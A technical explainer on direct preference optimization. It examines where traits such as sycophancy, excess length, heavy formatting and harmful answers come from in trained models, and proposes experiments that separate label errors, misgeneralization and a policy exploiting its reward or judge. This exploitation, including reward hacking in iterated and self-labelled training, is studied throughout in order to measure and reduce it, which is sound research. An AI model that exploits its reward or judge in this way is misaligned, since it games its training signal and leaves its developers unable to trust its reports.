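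Xiao and Aranguri then confirmed the link by retraining. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%, to 1.7%. Removal is the cleaner test of where the behaviour came from, because swapping labels also trains the model towards refusal. The remaining harmful answers could come from bad pairs that the ranking missed or from a source outside the labels, such as displacement.

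The same method failed for sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 highly ranked pairs from OLMo 3's data without reducing how often the model gave in to objections. They also found that about 75,000 randomly selected pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect. If almost every pair contributes a little to the behaviour, removing the highest-ranked ones leaves enough others to produce it.

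For formatting, the evidence from real DPO data is only correlational. Xiao and Aranguri also linked groups of preference pairs to bold section titles and to longer replies to greetings, but they retrained only for the harmful behaviour because each test required a full DPO run. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) links single examples to behaviours. It links one example, a refusal to write about murdering a warthog, to more refusals of requests about religious and ethnic groups and fewer refusals of requests about copyright. It presents such links as hypotheses for retraining studies to test.

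## Does a separate reward model return when pairs are labelled by a model or refreshed during training?

A separate reward model returns when a model labels the preference pairs, and researchers can test that model for errors of its own. The policy can exploit those errors if the model labels new pairs of the policy's answers in every round, because the policy can then learn to write answers that the model overrates. Labelling a fixed set of pairs once doesn't allow this, because the model never scores the answers that the policy learns to write.

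### How developers label pairs

Developers often replace human raters with a judge, which is either a reward model or a language model prompted to compare answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes a typical method for DPO in which several models answer each prompt and a judge ranks the answers. The Allen Institute for AI used this method for its open models Tulu 3 and OLMo 2.

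The institute's technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more mixed approach. For the version of OLMo 3 that reasons at length before answering, all the pairs follow the rule described earlier, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, because there were too few open reasoning models to build a varied pool. The ordinary chat version combines pairs made by this rule with pairs ranked by a GPT judge.

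When the developers replaced GPT-4o with a better judge, GPT-4.1, and updated the pool of models that wrote the answers, the new pairs were no improvement over OLMo 2's data and sometimes made the trained model worse. The developers suspect that most models in the pool had become so capable that their answers hardly differed. They then had weak models answer every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

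Both the judge and the size rule favoured longer answers, so for chat and multi-turn prompts the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

These open recipes can't show how common model-labelled pairs are in commercial systems, because the developers of those systems publish little about their preference data. Not all open developers use DPO. According to *Olmo 3*, most recent efforts to build reasoning models did no preference training.

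### Fixed pairs

In the simplest set-up, models write the answers, a judge model labels each pair once, and DPO trains a policy on the labelled pairs. A trait in the trained policy may come from the people whose preferences the judge imitates, from the judge's own errors, or from the policy extending a pattern in the labels too far.

Researchers can check the judge with matched pairs, as they would an explicit reward model. If the judge's labels agree with people's but the trained model still writes too many lists, the error probably arose in the policy.

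*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts the gold-reward design to judges. A single gold-standard judge labels the data used to train other judges, then evaluates those judges and the policies trained with them, so researchers can measure the two kinds of error separately.

With fixed pairs, the policy can't search for answers that the judge overrates, but it can learn any feature that predicts the labels. The size rule shows how easily this happens. Suppose the larger model uses some feature in a share p of its answers and the smaller model uses it in a share q. Someone who sees only that feature can pick out the chosen answer with probability

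1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the larger model uses bold headings in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the headings alone identify the chosen answer 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. With many writers, bold headings may appear in the chosen answer of some pairs and the rejected answer of others, so they predict the label less well.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* compares lengths in a judge-labelled dataset with lengths in datasets written by two models.

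| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

The Qwen models in the table are the ones used for OLMo 3, and the rule favours length much more strongly than the judge does. The OLMo 2 models' answers differ little in length but do differ in format. A simple classifier using only the formatting marks in answers to maths questions scored a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models, and essentially every time for another pair of models.

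The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each kind of data. Judge-labelled pairs raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while pairs from two models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The higher reward accuracy on two-model pairs therefore came from learning something that didn't improve the answers.

"Reward misgeneralization" describes this better than the paper's term, "reward hacking", because the policy wrote no answers during training and no judge scored any. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, gave better results than two-model pairs for three of the four policies tested. That supports the explanation based on the writers' habits, although no experiment tested it directly by removing the formatting differences. The nine-model data still did much worse than the judge-labelled data.

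A model may also learn something other than what a label is meant to convey. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used DPO to train Nemotron-8B on maths answers written by a smaller model. The model scored 57.3% when the chosen answers were correct and the rejected ones wrong, and 56.6% when this was reversed. Correctness therefore accounted for little of what the model learned from these pairs.

### New pairs in every round

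In iterated DPO, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a judge picks the best and the worst. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the new policy generates the answers for the next round. Online training does the same with fresh answers at every step.

This brings back the feedback loop of RLHF. If the judge slightly overrates bold text, the policy learns to use more of it. Some of its next answers then contain even more bold text, which the judge may prefer again. The growth of formatting over repeated rounds, described earlier, fits this pattern. The policy could therefore exploit the judge as it would a reward model in RLHF, and researchers can test for this in the same way.

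Fresh pairs also reduce the error that comes from generalizing from old answers, because they include the kinds of answers the policy has started to write. Training then depends more on whether the judge is right about these new answers. Fresh pairs also change the mix of comparisons, which matters if the policy is too limited to fit them all.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied both errors in one experiment in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter gold model. They then used the labels either to train a policy on the fixed pairs with IPO, or to train a separate preference model that labelled fresh answers for online IPO. The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters.

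Quality rose and then fell with both methods. Online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. This advantage can't come from extra preference data, because both methods started from the same gold labels.

The preference model ranked the online policy's answers more accurately than the trained policies did, but its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data. Tang and colleagues suggest that this drop in accuracy partly explains the online policy's decline. Exploitation requires a growing error of this kind, and they could measure it because the preference model was a separate network.

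The fixed-data policies had a different problem. Their accuracy in ranking the training pairs had little relation to the quality of their answers, and two further tests suggest that poor data wasn't the main cause:

- The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. This barely improved on the original fixed data, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to online training.
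- They had finished online policies write both answers in each pair, and had the gold model label them. A policy trained on these better answers improved only slightly on the starting model.

The second result is especially useful for attribution because the gold labels are correct by definition, so the judge can't have caused the poor result. Training worked better when the starting model had written at least one answer in each pair, which suggests the policy learns most from answers similar to its own.

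These models were small by current standards. When the researchers increased the policy to 11 billion parameters, online training still had an advantage, but a smaller one. The experiment supports separating the judge's errors on new answers from the policy's failure to turn correct labels into good answers.

### When the model labels its own answers

A DPO-trained model can also rank its own answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, which starts from a model already trained with DPO. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and its implicit reward selects the best and the worst. DPO then trains on these pairs, with the current model as the new reference model. In the next round, the implicit reward compares the newest model with the one before it.

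Self-labelling can compound a preference for long answers, as in this idealized calculation, which isn't from the paper. Suppose the first DPO run triples the odds of a long answer against a short one. If the new labels follow the implicit reward's Bradley-Terry probabilities, and training reaches the optimum with the same beta, each extra round triples the odds again. After two extra rounds, the odds are 27 times what they were before DPO.

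In general, k extra rounds have the same effect as dividing the original beta by k + 1. One extra round is therefore like training a second policy against the first policy's frozen implicit reward with half the beta, which was the earlier suggestion for restoring a gap between policy and reward. The rounds add no information about what raters want, so they strengthen errors as much as real preferences. DICE may strengthen both even more, because it always marks the highest-scoring answer as chosen.

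Length is a clear example of the danger. In the first round, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, whereas lengths in the original UltraFeedback data were almost balanced. Chen and colleagues think the likely cause is that human raters prefer longer answers.

Some of the gap probably comes from the artefact described earlier, which makes a model's implicit reward tend to rise with the length of its own answers. This only misleads the researcher when it occurs in a regression, but in DICE it affects the labels, so the next model learns to write longer answers.

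Chen and colleagues corrected the labels by subtracting a penalty for each character. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2 for Zephyr 7B after one round of training only on its own labels. Before that round, its win rate was 10.7% and its length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

| Length penalty | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 13.3% | 2,570 |
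| Enough to balance the pairs | 19.3% | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| Twice as much | 9.1% | 14.4% | 876 |

Without the balancing penalty, the ordinary win rate rose by 4.7 points but the length-controlled rate rose by only 0.6, so most of the apparent improvement came from length. With it, both rates rose by more than six points. Self-labelling can therefore improve a model, but only after researchers correct an error they already know about.

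The full method also mixes in some of the original preference pairs. Over two rounds, it raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate to 20.7% and a Llama 3 8B model's from 18.2% to 27.6%. Training Zephyr again on the original pairs alone raised its rate to 13.4% after one round but lowered it to 5.0% after two. Chen and colleagues didn't see continued improvement beyond three rounds of DICE.

They also found that Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. The pairs came from a dataset made by taking the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, after the length correction, from each set of 16, so their scores were unusually far apart. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the usual finding that implicit rewards generalize worse.

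By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that their policies ranked their own answers no better than chance. They used much smaller models and didn't select answers that the implicit reward rated very differently. An implicit reward may detect large differences between a model's answers but miss small ones.

When a model labels its own pairs, training can exploit the reward as in RLHF, because the implicit reward scores new answers and training reinforces those it overrates. Researchers can save that reward at the start of a round and test it on matched pairs, but they can't correct it separately from the model that produced it.

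### Does cautious DPO make later exploitation worse?

Developers may also add a separate judge after DPO. OLMo 3's reasoning version then undergoes reinforcement learning, where a language model, by default Qwen3 32B, scores its open-ended chat answers. Qwen3 32B also wrote the chosen answers for DPO, so the same habit could enter the model at both stages. The developers removed the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage and report that this didn't cause over-optimization.

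In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a higher beta during DPO makes a model exploit a reward model more in later training, even though a higher beta keeps the model closer to its reference model. They trained Qwen3 14B on UltraFeedback with betas of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version further with reinforcement learning on maths questions. They used the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and accuracy on the questions as the measure of true performance.

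The paper's measure of damage adds up the periods when the learned reward rose more than accuracy, relative to their starting values. It increased with beta, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. But three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order one time in six, so the order alone can't support the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level. The paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much the results vary by chance.

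Raising the DPO beta in this experiment also strengthens the penalty in the reinforcement learning stage, so the difference may not come from DPO. The reward models were trained on general chat data, but the true measure was accuracy in maths, so reward and accuracy could diverge even without exploitation.

The damage measure is unreliable too. At the lowest beta, the gap between reward and accuracy fell to about minus three million. The formula divides by the starting accuracy plus a constant of about 10⁻⁷, so a rise in accuracy from zero to 36% would be enough to produce that number. The measure counts only positive gaps, so it would leave out such an improvement. By Sahoo and colleagues' definition, a negative gap means that accuracy rose more than the reward, but they interpret it as the reward overestimating performance.

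Their proposed mechanism has little support either. They argue that a higher beta makes the model's answers less varied, but their proof shows the opposite, and the measured variety was nearly the same at all three betas. The high-beta model's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data, not further from it. The experiment doesn't establish that cautious DPO increases later exploitation. It also doesn't show exploitation within DPO, because the later stage used reinforcement learning with explicit reward models.

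## Which experiments could separate the sources in a DPO-trained model?

No single experiment separates all three sources in a DPO-trained model. Researchers can isolate much of what the labels contribute and find where the implicit reward diverges from raters' judgments. But they can't hold the reward fixed while they vary the policy, because the same parameters determine both. Several interventions partly separate the sources, and most change more than the researcher intends.

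### Changing the labels

Gold labels give the most control. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model both to label summarization pairs and to evaluate the policies trained with DPO and related losses. Because the same model defines quality in both steps, any fall in quality must come from training, but the experiment can't separate misgeneralization from exploitation.

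In a gold-reward experiment on a trait, the labels should also reflect how much the gold scores differ. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher scorer as chosen. Suppose the gold model scores the longer of two otherwise equal answers slightly higher, enough to imply a 55% chance of choosing it. Under their rule, the longer answer would win every such pair, making a slight preference look absolute. Drawing each label at random with the implied probability avoids this, although Gao and colleagues tried it and got noisier results.

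With human labels, researchers can remove the correlation between the label and the trait by dropping, reweighting or flipping pairs until answers with more of the trait win half the time. They then train again. If the new model shows less of the trait, the labels contributed to it. Singhal and colleagues did this for explicit reward models by dropping pairs, and Blank and colleagues flipped the labels on a whole dataset for DPO.

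Flipping pairs also teaches the model that worse answers are better. Xiao and Aranguri included a control for this. Flipping 30,000 randomly chosen pairs in OLMo 2's data cut harmful answers from 7.6% to 5.0%, while flipping the pairs they had identified as responsible cut them to 1.7%. Nearly half of the improvement could therefore come from flipping labels, regardless of which pairs are chosen. Both versions also lowered the model's score on a maths benchmark by about four points. An experiment that flips pairs on a trait needs a comparison in which an equal number are flipped at random.

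Balancing the data on one trait can also affect others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias may redirect optimization to features that accompany it, and names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length. It also cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Balancing that removes a trait may therefore also remove some wanted behaviour.

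### Changing the answers

A researcher could also keep the raters' preferences fixed and change which answers they compare. With few labels, the trait may change with the mix of pairs because a new mix changes which answers the training data covers. Repeating the experiment with more data should reduce this effect of scarcity. If the trait still changes with the mix however many labels there are, the likely source is misspecification, meaning the policy is too limited to fit all the pairs.

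Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example is the clearest case so far. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes a method that could do something similar with language models, though its purpose is to spend a labelling budget well. The method generates a large pool of answers to each prompt and chooses which pairs to label, and one fixed Bradley-Terry model supplies every label. Eight answers give 28 possible pairs, so a researcher could draw two different training sets from the same answers, one with many comparisons between long and medium answers. No published experiment seems to have done this for a trait.

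Researchers can also have the same raters, using the same standards, judge answers from the region that the policy has moved to, and add those pairs to the training data. If the trait then shrinks, the policy had gone beyond what the raters wanted. But the new pairs also enlarge the dataset and change its mix, so a fair control adds the same number of new pairs from the original region.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) comes close to this. It used a gold reward model to label freshly sampled pairs during training, but its policies stayed near the reference model, so there was little drift to correct. The timing of the new pairs also matters. Tang and colleagues reproduced the policy from an online run by training a fresh policy on that run's saved pairs in their original order. Light shuffling made little difference, unlike the full shuffle described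 earlier. Adding all the new pairs at once is therefore a different intervention from adding them as the policy changes.

### Changing the training

One experiment is to train an explicit reward model on the same pairs, from the same starting model and with the same loss, so that it differs from DPO's implicit reward only in how the reward is computed. If both rewards favour padded answers, the data are the more likely source, though both could have generalized wrongly in the same way. If only the implicit reward favours them, the cause is DPO's use of answer probabilities to compute the reward.

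Razin and colleagues made this comparison for accuracy, but not for particular traits. They also tested a reward model that prompts the network to judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It behaved much like the ordinary explicit reward models, so the extra output layer doesn't explain why they differ from DPO. This kind of comparison can't explain why the policy changed, because the explicit reward model wasn't used to train it.

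Varying beta and the stopping time while keeping the data and labels fixed shows how the trait grows with distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues did this for overall quality, using seven betas. But every run changes the implicit reward as well as the policy. Comparing runs at equal KL divergence helps only a little, because a policy can move far in directions unrelated to the trait.

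A sharper test would be to train at several betas and measure the gap between two answers' implicit rewards, using pairs that differ in the trait. In theory, this gap equals the true reward gap at the exact optimum, whatever the beta. If the measured gap stays level, the trait grows at low beta only because lowering beta changes the objective's optimum. If the gap widens as beta falls, training has added an error of its own. The test requires several labels per pair, because with a single label no finite gap minimizes the loss.

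### Tracing a trait to single pairs

The influence of a pair is the change in the model's behaviour when that pair is missing from training. Measuring it exactly would take one full run per pair, or 378,341 extra runs for OLMo 2. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) builds instead on the influence function, an approximation based on gradients. If v measures the behaviour, a pair's influence under the DPO loss is approximately

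β · σ(−m) · ∇v · H⁻¹ · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here m is the pair's margin, each ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises the quantity after it fastest, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the pair encouraged the behaviour.

The factor σ(−m) falls to 0.7% at a margin of 5, so the estimate can make a pair that shaped the model early in training look irrelevant by the end. Xiao and Aranguri used LESS, a related method that omits H and averages over several checkpoints, which should reduce the problem. They compared it with their activation-based ranking and with a language model that scored answers for toxicity. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after they removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained. Without removal, the rate was 7.6%.

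| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | none |
| Gradient influence (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | $320 |
| Activation similarity | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | $30 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | $500 |

All three methods beat random removal at every size. Smaller differences between the methods mean little, because the reported error ranges cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and random removal alone produced rates 1.5 points apart. In another test, removing every pair whose chosen answer came from one of four over-represented models cut harmful answers to as little as 1.2%.

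Influence estimates can identify the pairs responsible for a trait, but someone still has to read those pairs and decide whether the labels reflect a real preference, a labelling mistake or something harmless that the model generalized badly. The estimates are also of little use when a trait comes from the small effects of almost every pair, as seems to be the case for OLMo 3's sycophancy.

### Four measurements

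A simpler scheme measures the trait directly. The researcher takes pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in how much of the trait they have, and records how often raters choose the answer with more of it and how often the implicit reward is higher for that answer. The researcher does this once with answers like those in the original data and once with answers like those the policy now writes.

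Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten answers are a good template for the pairs. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites only the chosen answer, removing features such as padding or formatting, and measures how much the reward margin changes and whether the preference flips. This shows how sensitive a reward is to the trait, but raters must also judge the rewritten pairs before anyone can call that sensitivity an error.

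*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines accuracy by which answer has the higher score, with half credit for ties. That suits ordinary accuracy, but counting the implicit reward's choices this way would be misleading here. If 55% of raters prefer the longer answer in every pair, a reward that has learned this exactly gives the longer answer the higher score every time. It would appear to favor longer answers by 45 percentage points more than the raters do, even though it matches their preferences exactly.

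It is better to treat the implicit reward as a simulated rater that chooses the longer answer with probability σ(m). DPO often makes margins too large, so the researcher should first rescale them all by one factor, fitted on ordinary held-out pairs with several votes each. Gao and colleagues corrected their proxy reward models similarly.

The numbers below are invented. They describe a model whose answers have grown from 80 tokens to 200 during DPO.

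| Answers in the pairs | Raters choose the longer | Implicit reward chooses the longer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the original data, about 80 tokens | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
| Like the policy's answers, about 200 tokens | 40% | 81% | 41 points |

Raters mildly prefer longer answers in the original range, so some of the added length faithfully reflects their preference. The 7-point gap between the implicit reward and the raters in that range measures misgeneralization on familiar answers. The gap grows by 34 points outside that range, and this increase measures error away from the data. By 200 tokens, the raters prefer shorter answers, while the implicit reward favours longer ones more strongly than at any earlier point.

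If raters had instead chosen the longer answer 78% of the time in the second row, the gap would be only 3 points, which would mean they wanted the new length even though they had never rated such answers. If the gap were 7 points in both rows, the whole error would already have been present on familiar answers.

A sample of 100 pairs is too small. With one vote on each pair, the raters' share has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 7-point gap could be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The researcher should also compare the raters and the reward pair by pair, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the averages.

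A third model should write the answers for the second row, because an implicit reward tends to rise with length on its own policy's samples. On answers from another model q, the average log-ratio is

average of log(π_θ / π_ref) = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π_θ)

If q is much closer to the policy than to the reference model, the average is positive and the earlier problem returns. A q about equally far from both models, prompted to write at the policy's usual length, would largely avoid this. The researcher can check this without labels by computing the left-hand side.

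No published study seems to have run the whole scheme on a DPO-trained model. The closest precedent for the second row is Tang and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, in which a policy trained on fixed pairs ranked an online policy's answers. But they measured overall accuracy in a single run, and the online policy's answers may not resemble those of the policy being tested.

### What the four measurements miss

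The scheme can't separate a wrong reward from the policy's pursuit of it. Suppose every pair in the second row has the same margin and needs no rescaling. A choice rate of 81% then means a margin of 1.45. With a beta of 0.1, it also means that training multiplied the odds of the longer answer by e^14.5, or about two million. The margin and the change in odds describe the same change in the model. The table would look the same whether the model learned that length is good and acted on it, or training lowered the probability of the rated answers and let the long ones gain.

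It can also miss a correct preference that has become a strong habit. Suppose raters and the implicit reward both choose the longer answer 55% of the time in both rows. Every gap is zero, but the model's answers may have doubled in length, because the RLHF objective can amplify a mild preference that much. To tell whether the answers grew more than the objective requires, we would also need the length of the optimal policy's answers, which the four numbers don't include.

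With a gold reward, a researcher can estimate that length by sampling answers from the reference model and weighting each by e^(reward / β). In the earlier illustration, where an answer 50 tokens longer won 55% of the time, the optimal average at β = 0.1 was about three standard deviations above the reference model's. Only about one sample in 700 is at least that long, so the estimate would need many thousands of samples. At β = 0.5, the shift is 0.6 standard deviations, and a few hundred samples might be enough. With human raters, the researcher would first have to fit a reward to their votes, and that reward could be wrong.

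### The same measurements in two-stage RLHF

An explicit reward model could produce almost the same four numbers. For example, it might score the longer answer higher in 60% of familiar pairs and 78% of pairs of 200-token answers (these numbers are also invented), with the raters' choices the same as before. The difference appears when the researcher repeats the second measurement on the same pairs during training.

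| Point in training | RLHF: reward model chooses the longer | RLHF: answer length | DPO: implicit reward chooses the longer | DPO: answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78% | 80 | 50% | 80 |
| Halfway | 78% | 130 | 68% | 130 |
| End | 78% | 200 | 81% | 200 |

In RLHF, the error in the reward exists before the policy changes, and it stays the same while the answers get longer. The extra length from one row to the next must therefore come from further optimization against the same reward. In DPO, the implicit reward scores all answers equally at first and changes along with the policy, so no row shows the reward without its effects on the policy.

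A frozen reward also allows a test of what kind of error the policy is finding. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both follow normal distributions, true quality should rise with the proxy score at the rate

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, each extra point of proxy score brings three quarters of a point of real improvement, so quality never falls as the proxy score rises. In the experiments quality did fall, so simple noise can't have been the only error. DPO doesn't allow this test, because its average implicit reward only measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model.

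RLHF researchers can replace one part as well. Gao and colleagues trained a larger policy with the same reward model, and Shi and colleagues limited the reward model and the policy separately. To test the example above, a researcher could collect ratings of 200-token answers, retrain the reward model until it agrees with the raters about them, and repeat the reinforcement learning with the same settings. If the answers reached only 110 tokens, 90 of the 120 extra tokens would have depended on the reward model's error. The researcher still couldn't divide those 90 tokens between misgeneralization and exploitation, because both the error and the optimization were needed to produce them.

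Retraining a DPO model with the same ratings added would show whether its answers get shorter, but it would change the reward and the policy together. Training a second policy against the frozen implicit reward, as suggested earlier, would make every comparison in the RLHF half of the table possible, but only for that second policy.
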